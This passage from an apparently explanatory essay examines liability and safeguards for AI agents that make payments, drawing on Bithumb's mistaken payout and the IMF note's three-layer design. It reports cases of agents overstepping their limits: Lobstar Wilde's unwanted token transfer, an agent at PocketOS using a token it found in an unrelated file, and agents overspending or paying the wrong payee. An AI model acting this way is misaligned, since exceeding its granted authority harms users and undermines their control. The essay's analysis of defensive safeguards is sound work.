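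Bithumb could not recover the rest by correcting its own ledger, because customers had already sold those 1,788 bitcoins and the buyers were entitled to keep them. 박 (2026), in *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*, reports that Bithumb made up the difference from its own assets. The coins were worth around $127 million at the time. Bithumb then had to recover the proceeds from the customers who had sold them.

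Bithumb took 35 minutes to stop the $44 billion mistake, and it seems to have recovered nearly all of them. In March it sued four customers for money it hadn't got back. The claims total about 644 million won, or somewhat over $400,000, which is about a thousandth of a percent of the original amount. Bithumb has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final. The court will rule on the largest, for about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027, so the litigation will have lasted at least ten months.

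The mistake also affected people who hadn't received the bitcoins. Reuters' *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users* reports that the price of bitcoin on Bithumb briefly fell 17%. People who sold during that slump lost money, and removing the mistaken credits didn't reverse their sales. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bithumb paid its users about 2.5 billion won in compensation.

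If Lobstar Wilde and its beneficiary had both held accounts at one exchange, that exchange could have frozen the tokens and moved them back, at least during the first few minutes. Users of such an exchange accept the risk that its operator could also freeze an honest customer's money by mistake. An operator with this power can also have a duty to use it. 박 mentions a 2024 judgment that ordered the operator of Upbit, another Korean exchange, to pay about 147 million won after it failed to return a customer's misdirected coins before their price collapsed.

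Asia Business Daily also reports criticism that Bithumb's payout needed no second approval. A second person might well have noticed that the reward for joining a promotion was $140 million. A simple rule refusing any reward above, say, 100,000 won might also have blocked the payout, without relying on an employee's attention.

### Did the user authorise it?

Bithumb knew who had made the mistake, but when an agent buys the wrong thing, the loss could usually fall on the user, the bank, the merchant or the company that supplies the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that the agent itself can't be held responsible under existing US law.

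Most of the rules depend on whether the payment was *authorised*. This used to be easier to decide, because a thief with a stolen card had no authority and a customer who typed in their card number did. An agent may have permission to make payments in general but not a particular one, and the user may not have considered whether to allow it.

Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank "largely settled", mostly in the bank's favour. For debits and other electronic transfers, a user who gives an agent credentials is responsible for what the agent does with them until the user tells the bank to stop. A credit card payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. For wires, if the bank follows in good faith a security procedure agreed with the customer, the customer is generally bound even by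 an order that nobody authorised.

Others find the legal position less clear. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses onto customers. These views are compatible with Goodwin's, since a regulator may want to change a rule even if it is clear about who pays today.

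Even on Goodwin's reading, the dispute between the user and the agent's supplier is unresolved, because the statutes don't cover it. It falls under the general law of principal and agent, which is applied case by case. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never said that the connection had to be possible, but a human travel agent would have known this, and the user can argue that the condition was implied.

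Wagman (2026) makes the general point in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." But an agent without any authority to judge would be of little use, because the user would have to specify every detail of the flight. The user needs to decide how much judgement to delegate, and on which decisions.

There are decent arguments for making either the user or the supplier bear the loss. The user chose the agent, set its task and benefits when it works. If users never paid for an agent's mistakes, they would have little reason to set limits, and some would claim a mistake whenever they changed their minds. The supplier knows how often the agent fails and can improve it, while a user can't inspect the model. The supplier can also spread the losses over all its customers through its prices. For ordinary consumers and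 errors that a competent human assistant wouldn't make, it seems to me better for the supplier to bear the loss, though it would need some protection against users who misreport what they asked for.

Banks are worse placed to prevent the mistake. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If the shopper said "under $500" and the agent spent $5,000, the bank sees a valid card, a real merchant and an amount within the credit limit.

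The case is harder when an agent uses credentials it was never given, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token in an unrelated file. If an agent used a card number it found that way, the user could argue that nobody had furnished the card to the agent. The bank could reply that the user had given the agent access to the file. It isn't clear from the rules Goodwin describes which argument would prevail.

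By these standards, Lobstar Wilde's transfer was probably authorised. Pash had given the agent full control of the wallet and says he told it to do whatever it wanted. He hadn't wanted the transfer, but he would struggle to show that the agent had broken an instruction. Even a court that disagreed could only have ordered the recipient to pay, and the recipient had made a tenth of what the tokens were supposedly worth.

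### The IMF note

Davidovic and Tourpe would address the problem before any money moves. They note that an AI agent can respond differently to the same request at different times, while a payment system has to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same instruction always has the same result. In their view, the payments industry has used AI safely for decades, and the danger is in letting an unpredictable system make irreversible payments without proper controls.

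They divide a payment into three layers:

1. **Intent.** The agent works out what the user wants, compares offers and prepares a payment instruction.
2. **Authorisation.** Software with fixed rules checks the instruction against the user's permission, spending limits, sanctions lists and so on. It rejects the instruction or sends it back to the agent if anything doesn't match.
3. **Settlement.** The payment system carries out the approved instruction exactly as it stands, with legal finality.

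Suppose a user asks for the latest book on some subject at the best price, with a limit of $50. The first layer lets the agent search creatively, but if the agent proposes a $400 rare edition, the second layer blocks it. The third layer involves no interpretation.

Agents would thus stay out of settlement altogether. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle, not a demand for regulation, and the views are theirs, not the IMF's. They concede in a footnote that an agent could in principle do limited jobs at the settlement layer, such as checking or reconciling records, but they would rather give up some efficiency there to keep legal certainty and accountability.

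The principle is sensible, but it would have prevented few of the mistakes described here. Lobstar Wilde wasn't involved in settlement, which Solana's software carried out without error. The agent that pays the wrong furniture company isn't involved in settlement either. Keeping agents out of settlement ensures that the system makes the approved payment, even if the approval was a mistake.

So nearly all of the protection comes from the middle layer, and how well that layer works depends on its rules. Pash's agent had a wallet with no such rules, as far as his account shows. Like Mao and colleagues' gate on irreversible actions, the middle layer needs something to check an action against. Nobody can write a fixed rule for "the company I meant", although a list of approved payees comes close.

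### What each safeguard can't do

Wallet software and card issuers can enforce **spending limits** without trusting the agent. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent can make the same mistake repeatedly. If $m$ is the most it may spend at once, $k$ the number of payments it can make per hour, $t$ the hours before someone notices, and $B$ the total budget, the possible loss is

$$\min(B,\; m k t).$$

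With a limit of $500 per payment, the agent could lose $30,000 by making ten payments an hour for six hours without supervision. A budget of $1,000 a day would limit the loss to $1,000. Six hours is a reasonable assumption, since Pash found on the morning of the transfer that his agent had been stuck for longer.

Pash had in effect set a budget by putting only $50,000 in the wallet, but this failed because strangers added tokens worth several times as much. A limit on the value leaving the wallet would have worked better, but the software would need a reliable price for each token. Published valuations of LOBSTAR differ by almost a factor of two. Limits also don't prevent small mistakes, and they block large payments that the user wants.

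Even so, there is a good case for letting agents pay for ordinary things within a spending limit. Suppose an agent has a $200 limit and wastes all of it on one purchase in 500. The expected loss is 40 cents per purchase, which many people would gladly pay to avoid approving each one.

A **delay** holds a payment for a while so that someone can cancel it. Chloe reports that some developers are trying delays for transfers above a threshold, or requiring a second signature. A one-hour hold might have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, since people on X noticed the transfer and began alerting Pash. But they noticed because the transfer had happened in public, and nobody would have noticed a $5,000 invoice waiting in a queue unless the user had looked.

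Delay also removes the benefit of finality, because a seller who knows that the buyer can cancel until tomorrow will wait until tomorrow to ship. That is acceptable for furniture but not for a taxi ride. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for large or risky payments, but they note that the wait can leave a bank or company that times its payments carefully short of cash.

With **escrow**, a third party holds the money until a condition is met, such as delivery. This would help the user whose agent paid the wrong furniture company, because no furniture would arrive and the money would go back. It would not help if the agent had ordered ten chairs instead of one from the right company, because the seller would deliver ten chairs and satisfy the condition. A gift like Lobstar Wilde's has no condition to meet. Escrow also needs someone to decide disputes, who must be paid and can be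 wrong.

A **signed mandate** is a record of what the user allowed, with a digital signature that others can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Davidovic and Tourpe treat as the main tool of their middle layer, ties each payment to a mandate that specifies the scope, the limits and the agent's identity. This gives a bank the information it lacks today and would settle many arguments about what the user had said. According to Goodwin, Visa similarly requires suppliers of paying agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep the records.

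But a mandate can't contain conditions that the user didn't think of, such as allowing enough time to change planes, and it doesn't bring any money back. A mandate to spend up to $5,000 on furniture covers a mistaken $5,000 purchase as well as the intended one, and may weaken the user's position by proving that the agent had permission. Goodwin recommends that the record establish what the user reviewed, and that the agent pause for confirmation when the merchant or the amount is unusual. It also warns that showing users every merchant's terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive.

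Finally, an operator may want a **kill switch** that stops an agent from paying at all. It can't recall payments already made, so it has to work faster than the agent does. Davidovic and Tourpe add that an attacker who gains control of a badly designed switch can stop legitimate payments too. They prefer several switches in different parts of the system, with milder steps such as slowing payments before stopping them.

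Some of the cheapest protections need no new technology. Before paying a supplier $5,000 for the first time by wire, an agent can send $1 and ask the supplier, at a contact address from an earlier order, to confirm that it arrived. If the dollar went to the wrong company, the user loses only that dollar. The agent can also pay by card where the seller accepts one, which gives the user a right to dispute the charge. The seller bears the card fees and the risk of chargebacks, and may raise its price to cover them.
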